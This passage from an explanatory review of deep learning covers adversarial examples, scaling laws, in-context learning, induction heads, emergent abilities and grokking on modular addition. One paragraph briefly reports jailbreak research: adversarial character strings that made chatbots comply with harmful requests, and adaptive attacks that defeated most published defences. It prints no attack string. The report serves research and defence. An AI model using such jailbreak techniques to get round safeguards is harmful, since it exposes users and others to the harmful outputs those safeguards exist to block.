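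But nobody had used those tools to predict that large networks would generalise. Dziugaite and Roy computed their bound after deep learning had succeeded, and evaluating it requires a trained network. The bound also assumes a preference for simple solutions, which researchers are still trying to trace through guess-and-check studies. Wilson himself regards some abilities of neural networks as distinctive, above all learning their own representations. He explains convincingly why networks with more weights than examples can generalise well, but much less completely why a given network does.

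### Adversarial examples

Generalisation bounds and test sets both concern average performance on new inputs of the same kind as the training examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google and elsewhere looked for the worst inputs instead. They used the slope of a network's output to find the smallest change to a photograph that would make the network label it differently. The changes were too small for a person to notice, yet they made the network from the 2012 ImageNet competition label a school bus, a temple and several other things as ostriches. Networks with a different design or different training images also mislabelled many of these adversarial examples.

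Szegedy's group wrote that people had expected networks to give the same answer for any image very close to one they classified correctly. The evidence for that expectation comes from the same paper that showed it was wrong. Security researchers had been evading spam filters with small changes since 2004, but few people expected the best image recognisers to fail on invisible changes.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy gave a simple explanation a year later. In a unit with 10,000 inputs and weights of ±0.1, if each input randomly goes up or down by 0.01, the effects mostly cancel and the total changes by about 0.1. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total changes by 10, a hundred times as much. Random noise almost never matches the weights this closely, so ordinary tests do not reveal the problem. The sum of many small changes cannot be the only cause, since researchers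 at Kyushu University could make a network label a taxi as a dog by changing a single pixel, as the earlier article in Communications of the ACM describes.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT showed that the directions can carry real information. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, almost all the images looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them classified 63% of ordinary test images correctly. The alterations therefore contained patterns that people do not see but that help to predict the category of real photographs. On this account, some adversarial examples arise because networks learn features that generalise well but that no one chose.

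The best defence for images has been adversarial training, which adds such attacks to the training examples. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that may change each pixel by about 3% of its range. The best ordinary networks are close to 100% accurate on images that haven't been attacked. Bartoldson's group estimated that larger networks and more data would eventually raise accuracy under attack to about 90%, but that scaling this far would be impractical. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, partly because some attacks had changed what the picture showed.

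Robustness might require large networks. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that, under broad conditions, a network that fits m noisy examples of n numbers each needs about mn weights for its output to change only gradually with the input. About m weights can be enough for the fit alone. For CIFAR-10, mn is about 150 million, though the number of weights needed may be smaller in practice because neighbouring pixels are so similar. Large networks are not automatically robust.

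Language models have the same weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of apparently meaningless characters that, when added to a harmful request, made several commercial chatbots comply. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested twelve published defences against such attacks. Most of these defences had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

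## Language models: scaling laws and learning from the prompt

A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token in a text. If it gives the token that actually follows a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for 10%. Most large language models are transformers, networks whose layers let each position in the text draw information from earlier positions. They usually train on more tokens than they have weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. Because it processed most of those tokens only once, overfitting was a minor concern. Researchers wanted to know how fast the loss falls as models and training texts grow.

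### A power law for the loss

A loss L follows a power law in some quantity x if

L = c/x^α

When the loss follows a power law in x with exponent α, multiplying x by a given factor always divides the loss by the same factor. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the relationship is a straight line with steepness α. Learning theory had led researchers to expect an exponent of ½ or 1 when x is the number of training examples. With an exponent of ½, halving the loss takes four times as many examples.

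In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured how error fell with more training data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. Error followed a power law in all four areas, but the exponents ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. At 0.07, halving the error takes about 20,000 times as much data. Better network designs reduced the error at every data size without increasing the exponent.

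The old theory therefore predicted the form of the curve correctly but not its steepness. Part of the gap came from applying results about one fixed model to models whose size was chosen to suit the amount of data. When Hestness and colleagues kept a translation network at a fixed size, its error approached a floor with an exponent of 0.30 or 0.36, not far below the expected ½. When they chose the best size for each amount of data, as engineers do, the exponent was only 0.128. They called their measured values unexplained.

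Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers at OpenAI. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that turn tokens into vectors, and learned from up to 23 billion tokens of web text. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of tokens, they found

L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076 when size is the bottleneck

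L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095 when data is the bottleneck

The first formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with a billion weights and 2.25 for one with two billion. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 9.3% to 10.5%. Any doubling of size multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), a cut of about 5%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights.

The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. They hoped that somebody would find a theory that explained their equations as statistical mechanics explains the gas law.

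### How large a model to train

The laws were immediately useful for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the model's size and D is the amount of text, so if C is fixed, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in computation should go into model size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the computation, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

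This advice came from a separate fit, of the loss against the number of training steps, in which the benefit of further steps ran out quickly. It seems to conflict with the exponents for data and model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the exponent for data is larger, so increasing the text by a given factor should lower the loss more than increasing the model by the same factor. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their fits contradicted each other at large scales. At about a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, the loss predicted by one fit would fall below the lowest loss that another allowed for that amount of text. They expected the laws to break down at or before that point.

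Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 and several larger models that came after it all learned from about 300 billion tokens. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the cost of having too few weights and the third the cost of too little text. If α and β are equal and the product ND is fixed, the loss is lowest at

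D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

The right-hand side does not contain the compute budget, so as the budget grows, model size and the amount of training text should increase by the same factor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85A as values that match the usual rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight.

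Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights (70 billion, compared with 280 billion) but was trained on more than four times as many tokens (1.4 trillion, compared with 300 billion). It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests, and its accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, was more than seven percentage points higher.

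Hoffmann's group blamed the earlier advice mainly on the learning rate. Kaplan's group had lowered it on the same schedule in all runs, which made short runs look worse than they had to be. This explanation has not held up well. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Hoffmann's exponent without lowering the learning rate, and traced the disagreement to how the computation in the network's last layer was counted, an overlong warm-up at the start of training, and insufficient tuning. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributed it to the small size of Kaplan's models and to leaving some of their weights out of the count, which matters most in small models. Kaplan's results had followed straight lines over many orders of magnitude, but ordinary details of training and measurement were enough to make the advice wrong.

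Many developers now deliberately depart from Hoffmann's rule, because it minimises the compute needed to train a model without counting the compute needed to run it. In 2024 Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with eight billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. This is nearly a hundred times as many tokens per weight as the rule recommends, but a small model takes less compute to run.

### Three explanations of the exponent

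Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived the exponent from geometry. Suppose a network approximates a smooth curve by straight pieces. With twice as many pieces, each piece is half as long, its distance from the curve falls to a quarter, and the squared error falls to a sixteenth. On a surface, halving the size of the pieces takes four times as many of them, and in d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many. If the number of pieces is proportional to the number of weights, then

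L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Here d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary after the network has discarded whatever is irrelevant to its task. It is usually much smaller than the number of inputs. The value of d explains why the exponents are so small and why different designs trained on the same data have similar ones.

The formula fitted well when Sharma and Kaplan tested it on artificial tasks in which one network learned to imitate another with between 2 and 19 input features. For language, an exponent of 0.076 would require a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90 in a GPT model, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.044 or less. Their theory allows the loss to fall faster than the formula if the target has a simple structure, so the measurement does not refute the theory, but the theory did not predict the exponent. Small exponents need not have been a surprise.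 *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) notes that earlier theoretical work had already derived an error that shrinks as N^(−1/d), and that those who rediscovered such a law by experiment did not know of that work.

Other theorists looked at how the strength of patterns is distributed in the data. In Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, training picks up the strongest patterns first. If the k-th pattern contributes an amount proportional to k^(−(1+α)) to the loss, then a model that has learned the first n patterns still has a loss of about

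Σ k^(−(1+α)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α

which is a power law again. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) works this out for linear models. Adding more of a resource that is not the bottleneck gives an exponent of 1 whatever the data. Adding more of the scarce resource gives an exponent that depends on how quickly the patterns in the inputs and the target weaken. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) connects this spectrum with the dimension of the data, and reports that merging the categories of an image collection into broader ones left the exponent unchanged. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on the task.

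The spectral theory is exact for networks in the lazy regime, where their features stay fixed during training. Language models learn their features during training, so nobody knows in advance which patterns to count.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that the patterns are separate skills that a model either has or lacks, such as recalling a fact or carrying out a step of arithmetic. Training adds the most frequently useful skills first, and the k-th skill is useful with frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)). The sum above then applies unchanged. If each skill takes up the same number of weights, the exponent for size is α. If each skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, the exponent for data is α/(1 + α).

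To show that this can happen, they built a task from 500 small parity problems, some of which appeared far more often than others. Networks learned each problem rather suddenly, but the average loss over all 500 followed a smooth power law with roughly the predicted exponents.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. For Pythia, a family of public models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 after leaving out the largest model, which did not fit. The loss on most individual tokens fell gradually over several model sizes instead of dropping all at once, so they had to assume that most tokens depend on many skills. Their formula for data also does not match the measurements by Kaplan's group. An exponent of 0.076 for size implies 0.071 for data, but the group found 0.095, and the formula can never give a data exponent larger than the size exponent.

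*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports at least three distinct explanations of this kind of scaling. Researchers had measured the exponent for language before anyone applied these theories to it.

### Calculating an exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came closer to a real prediction. Their theory covers only the effect of more data. It starts from the fact that distant words in a text have less to do with each other than neighbouring ones. Suppose the correlation between two tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). In a text of P tokens, chance fluctuations in the measured correlations are of the order of 1/√P. A model can therefore use tokens only up to the distance at which the correlation sinks into the noise:

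n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

More context makes the next token easier to predict. If the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ), then substituting n* gives a loss above the floor proportional to

P^(−γ/(2β))

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories written by a language model) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

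With a hundred times as much text from TinyStories, the usable context becomes about 14 times as long, and the excess loss falls to 43% of its previous value. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on growing portions of both collections, and the slopes matched the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range they could test. When they rescaled the curves for different context lengths as the theory requires, the curves also fell on a single line.

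The formula contains no number that Cagnetta and colleagues could adjust to improve the fit, but it is not quite a prediction made before training. Counting cannot determine γ, because long passages almost never recur, so they estimated it from the losses of models trained on the same text. Several kinds of model gave the same value, including one that only counts matching passages, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The tests also used contexts of a few dozen tokens, whereas the largest models handle more than 100,000. And the theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, which the researchers expect not to hold for shallow networks.

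*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and derives a power law for the loss under some idealised assumptions. The derivation does not explain why the uncertainty of natural language has this form.

Some researchers look for the cause outside the data. Cagnetta and colleagues mention experiments by Maissam Barkeshli's group in which power laws appeared even though the training data, random walks on graphs, contained none. Another group traced power laws to the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) states that some explanations apply to squared error and are hard to transfer to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. Simon and colleagues consider predicting the exponents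 of these power laws in advance a decisive test for any theory, and they know of no framework that passes it reliably in realistic settings.

### What GPT-3 did with examples

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss but not what the model will be able to do at that loss. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text it is given to continue. When shown some English words with their French translations and one more English word, it would supply the French, without any change to its weights. Brown's group called this ability in-context learning.

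With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 64% without them. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly and got three-digit sums right about 80% of the time. But it did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

GPT-3's developers had been looking for in-context learning, surprising as it may seem in a model trained only to predict the next token. GPT-2, about a hundredth of the size, could already translate and summarise a little without special training, though badly. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale, and had built the model to find out. They published this account together with the result. But several of them had also co-written Kaplan's paper of January 2020, which appeared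 before GPT-3 was public and contains the remark that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

The basic idea also predated GPT-3. In 2001 Hochreiter and two colleagues trained an LSTM on many short sequences of examples, each from a different simple function, until it could learn a new function from its examples without changing its weights. They had designed the training for that purpose, whereas GPT-3 acquired the ability from ordinary text. Theory had neither predicted this nor ruled it out. A plausible explanation in hindsight is that web pages are full of lists, tables and repeated formats, and a model that can work out the pattern of a list will predict its next entry better.

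### Induction heads

In 2021 and 2022 researchers at Anthropic identified a mechanism that accounts for part of this ability. It is built from attention heads, the components through which a transformer moves information between positions. For each position i, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, q_i. For each position j up to i it computes a key, k_j, and a value, v_j. It then adds up the values with the weights

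a_ij = e^(q_i·k_j) / Σ_m e^(q_i·k_m)

so the positions whose keys best match the query contribute most. (Real models also divide the products by a constant.)

If each word is one token and the text so far is "Vera Lund laughed and Vera", a good guess for the next token is "Lund", even if the name never occurred in training. Two attention heads in successive layers can produce this guess.

| Position | Token | What the first head adds |
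|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vera | nothing |
| 2 | Lund | "the token before me is Vera" |
| 3 | laughed | "the token before me is Lund" |
| 4 | and | "the token before me is laughed" |
| 5 | Vera | "the token before me is and" |

The head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The head in the second layer is the induction head. At position 5, its query matches the key of any position preceded by "Vera", and here only position 2 qualifies. If the match scores 6 and all other positions score 0, position 2 gets 99% of the attention weight. The value copied from there raises the probability of "Lund". The same two heads work for any pair of tokens because they compare tokens by position and identity and don't store particular names.

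Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers of different sizes to find out how much of in-context learning depends on induction heads. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, this difference grew abruptly to about 0.4 and then changed little. Induction heads formed during the same short period, and the loss curve had a bump there. Single-layer models, which cannot build the two-step mechanism, showed no such change until the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough.

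The researchers also switched off individual heads. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated most of the in-context learning, which is good causal evidence. For large models with the usual additional layers, they acknowledged that their evidence was mainly that induction heads and in-context learning appeared at the same time.

Their measure is also broad, because any text gets easier to predict as it goes on, whether or not it contains a task with examples. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt switched off different kinds of heads in twelve language models and measured accuracy on tasks given by examples. In the larger models, accuracy depended mostly on heads that carry a summary of the task, not on induction heads. Many of these task heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Copying what followed last time may therefore be a step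 toward learning tasks from examples, and only part of the finished ability.

### Linear regression from the prompt

Natural text makes it hard to tell whether a model learns a task from the prompt or merely recognises one that it knows. Shivam Garg and colleagues at Stanford removed this ambiguity in 2022 by training transformers on numbers alone. Each prompt was a sequence of inputs and outputs

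x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_k

from a linear function, y = w·x, with 20 randomly chosen coefficients. The function was new for every prompt. After training, the network predicted the missing output about as accurately as least squares, the best possible method here. With 20 examples, which are just enough to determine the function, its error was close to zero.

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues then showed how an attention layer could do this by gradient descent. Start with w = 0 and take one step on the squared error of the examples:

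w = η Σ y_i x_i

The prediction for a new input x is therefore

w·x = η Σ y_i (x_i·x)

This is exactly what an attention head computes if the query is x, the keys are the x_i, the values are the y_i, and the head uses the products of the query and keys as weights, without the exponential. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.1, the sum is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. A second layer can take a second step, which raises the prediction to 4.5, and further steps bring it closer to the correct answer of 6.

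When von Oswald's group trained a single layer of this simplified kind, its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. Several groups later proved that such a step is the best this layer can do. Training by gradient descent had therefore produced a layer that carried out its own step of gradient descent, which nobody had programmed.

The gradient descent description is less accurate for deeper transformers, even on the same task. Deqing Fu and colleagues compared a transformer's predictions after each layer with the steps of known methods. The error fell much faster than gradient descent allows, in a pattern that resembled a version of Newton's method.

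The claim has even less support in real language models. Damai Dai and colleagues argued in 2022 that GPT models implicitly carry out gradient descent on their prompts, and reported that examples in the prompt changed the model's internal activity in a similar way to fine-tuning on them. Gilad Deutch and colleagues later found similarities of about the same size in untrained models, which cannot learn from a prompt. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues pointed out that the order of the examples makes no difference to a gradient step computed from all of them together, but can considerably alter a language model's answers. In their tests with a Llama model of seven billion weights, learning from the prompt and fine-tuning gave clearly different outputs.

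In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues had already done a simpler experiment, replacing the correct labels in the prompt with random ones. Accuracy on many classification tasks fell only slightly, although a gradient step on random labels would have taught the model nonsense. The models seem to have used the examples to identify the task and the form of the answer. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that the effect of wrong labels depends on model size. When the labels were systematically reversed, small models kept to the usual meanings, while the largest mostly followed the prompt. All these models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the results are better evidence about the gradient-descent explanation than about what current systems can learn from a prompt.

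### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Accuracy at arithmetic jumped between GPT-3 and the next smaller model, which had 13 billion weights. The smaller model got two-digit additions right only about half the time and three-digit ones less than a tenth of the time. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the curve for small models.

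Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the scoring. An answer of five digits counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the loss per digit is ℓ and the errors are independent, the probability of a correct answer is e^(−5ℓ). Suppose that each increase in scale halves the loss:

| Loss per digit | Probability of each digit | Probability of the whole answer |
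|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% |

The loss changes gradually as models grow, but a test that scores only whole answers shows no ability at first and then a steep rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for partly correct answers, the improvement was smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced artificial jumps in image networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

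The choice of score explains many of the published curves, but a score that credits only fully correct answers is often the one that matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Some jumps also remain when the score gives partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on several tests, models stayed at the level of guessing until their training loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous measures. Induction heads also form abruptly on any measure, though this change occurs during training, not between models of different sizes.

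Leading models of 2026 have no trouble with three-digit addition, and researchers have moved from arguing about whether jumps are real to arguing about whether they can be predicted. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. It also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Schaeffer and others identified one reason in 2024. The score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probability the model gives to the particular wrong answers offered as well as to the right one, and a scaling law for the loss does not predict the probabilities of those wrong answers.

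Chance also plays a part. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Near the critical size, some mastered a task while others failed almost completely, and larger models succeeded more often. A developer who trains only one model of each size would therefore see a sudden jump in performance, at a size that depends partly on the random starting weights.

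## A network that learned modular addition by its own method

Nobody can yet trace every step between a question and a large language model's answer, but researchers have come close for a network trained on one small task, modular addition. Adding two numbers modulo p means dividing their sum by p and keeping the remainder. Hours on a clock are added modulo 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. There are only p² possible questions, so a network can easily memorise the answers it sees in training, but it needs a rule to answer the rest.

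### Late success on arithmetic tables

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show its size or order. The best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. In that run, the network trained on half of the table, about 4,650 equations.

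The network answered almost all of the equations in the training half correctly after fewer than 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. Most engineers would have stopped training earlier, because the loss on the held-out equations rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000.

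They had chosen the settings of this run to emphasise the delay, including leaving out weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Adding it more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most other settings. In a table of permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the entries available for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training entries and the unseen entries rose together. The network never found the rule for some tables, including one for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 that had 95% of its entries available for training.

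The result went against a rule of thumb and filled a gap in the theory, since no theorem had ruled out such a delay. The rule was implicit in the practice of stopping training early, which Bengio had already followed with his vowel networks. Power and colleagues, who first presented their finding at a workshop in 2021, wrote in the later paper that practitioners were used to seeing only small improvements after the loss on new examples stopped falling.

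### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It memorised these pairs quickly and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

The network's first weights turn each number a into a point on a circle:

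(cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))

The whole number k is the frequency, which determines how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and the number 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). Adding the numbers means adding their angles, and two identities from school trigonometry do this without calculating the angles themselves:

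cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 5 and 4 they give (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2. In the transformer, the attention heads and the hidden layer compute the products. The output weights then compare the result with every possible answer c and give it the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the sum runs over the frequencies that the network uses. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

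| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to find the right answer, but the right answer then leads the next best by only 0.38. With all three frequencies, the lead is 3.5. Using several frequencies matters even more when p is large. Modulo 113 with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct one scores 1. With k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines removes the ambiguity. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five of the 56 distinct frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gave them somewhat different weights.

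Power and colleagues had already seen circles when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, but they had not worked out how the network used them.

### Taking the network apart

A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network computes them, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured the loss.

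| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units by formulas with one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the scores by the weighted sum of five cosines | 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the hidden layer's signals for the five frequencies | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so without the five frequencies the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five improved performance, which suggests that the rest of the activity was noise. This is stronger evidence than researchers have for induction heads in large language models, because here researchers tested whether the circles were both necessary and sufficient.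 The account is still incomplete, since 79 hidden units did not fit the formulas well enough to be replaced by them.

Four networks that started from other random weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies varied between networks. Nanda and colleagues also found versions of the method in networks with two layers and in networks with other values of p.

### Before the jump

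Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back to copies of the network saved earlier in training. They calculated one loss using only those frequencies, and a second loss using everything except those frequencies on the training examples.

During the first 1,400 passes the network memorised its examples, and removing the five frequencies made no difference. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses were nearly flat, but the loss without the five frequencies rose and the loss with only those frequencies began to fall, so the network's answers increasingly depended on the circles. The test loss dropped suddenly only after pass 9,400. The sum of the squared weights also fell sharply then, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. The method therefore formed gradually, and accuracy jumped when the memorised part stopped interfering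 with it.

This was possible only after training, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. A variant that tries all 56 frequencies doesn't need the finished network, but researchers still have to know that the network will use circles. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still calls grokking the setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

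### The clock and the pizza

Other networks add by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and named the method that Nanda's group had found the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which attention makes easy because a head multiplies values by attention weights that also depend on the input. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights, so that the network could only add the two positions and pass the result through rectified linear units, it still learned to add perfectly, using what they call the Pizza method.

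The Pizza method starts with the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one straight line through the centre, so the network has to determine which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. To do so it has to double the midpoint's angle. The approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

makes this possible with absolute values alone, which two rectified linear units can compute between them, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The score of an answer c for one circle is then about

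|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which gets small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the distance is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but 0.22 for 6 + 3, although both sums equal 2. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is exactly at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a single circle cannot distinguish the two sums. The Pizza method therefore needs several circles that fail on different pairs.

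Zhong and colleagues tested this by cutting the number of circles. With one circle, the network with fixed attention got 33% of the sums right, and its errors clustered at the differences a − b that the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91% right, while a network that used the Clock method got 100%. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for 75%.

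They then varied the attention continuously from fixed to normal. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which was higher for wider networks. Some combined the two, and many used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that added perfectly, only 34% met the researchers' strict criterion for circular positions, and with two to four layers only 6% to 12% did. In some of the others the numbers lay on a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left how these networks worked for later study. A perfect score therefore does not show which method a network uses, and Nanda and colleagues' finding that their networks consistently learned the same method depended partly on their choice of design.

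### Memorising gets more expensive

The network built the circles after it had already fitted its training examples, so reducing the number of mistakes cannot have been the reason. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argued that the reason was weight decay, which favours whichever solution produces a given score with smaller weights.

A simplified version of their argument treats the score for a training example as a sum g + m, where g comes from a circuit that generalises and m from one that memorises. Suppose that the cost in squared weights is

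P_G² g² + P_M² m²

where P_G and P_M are the sizes of the weights that each circuit needs for one unit of score. For a fixed total, the cost is lowest at

g/m = P_M²/P_G²

If memorising takes three times as much weight as generalising, the generalising circuit ends up supplying 90% of the score. The balance depends on the size of the training set, because a memorising circuit has to store each additional example, while a generalising circuit uses the same rule for all of them. Below some critical number of examples, memorising takes less weight.

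The theory led to predictions that nobody had tested. One was that a network that has already learned the rule should lose it if training continues on only a small part of the table. Varma and colleagues found this effect and named it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from perfect to almost zero once the remaining training set was smaller than a certain size. As the theory implies, this size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The same pattern appeared on several other tasks.

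Near the critical size, both circuits might contribute to the network's output. Of 200 networks trained close to that size, at least six clearly settled at partial accuracy, 83% in one example. Under the theory, this could happen but did not have to, because if scores grow fast enough as the weights grow, the most efficient solution uses only one circuit.

Since these predictions came before the experiments, they are good evidence that efficiency matters when there is weight decay. But Power and colleagues' best-known run had no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggested that gradient descent favours efficient circuits even without weight decay, which would also explain why the delay in that run was so long. They assumed, without explaining why, that the generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

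### Features that change late

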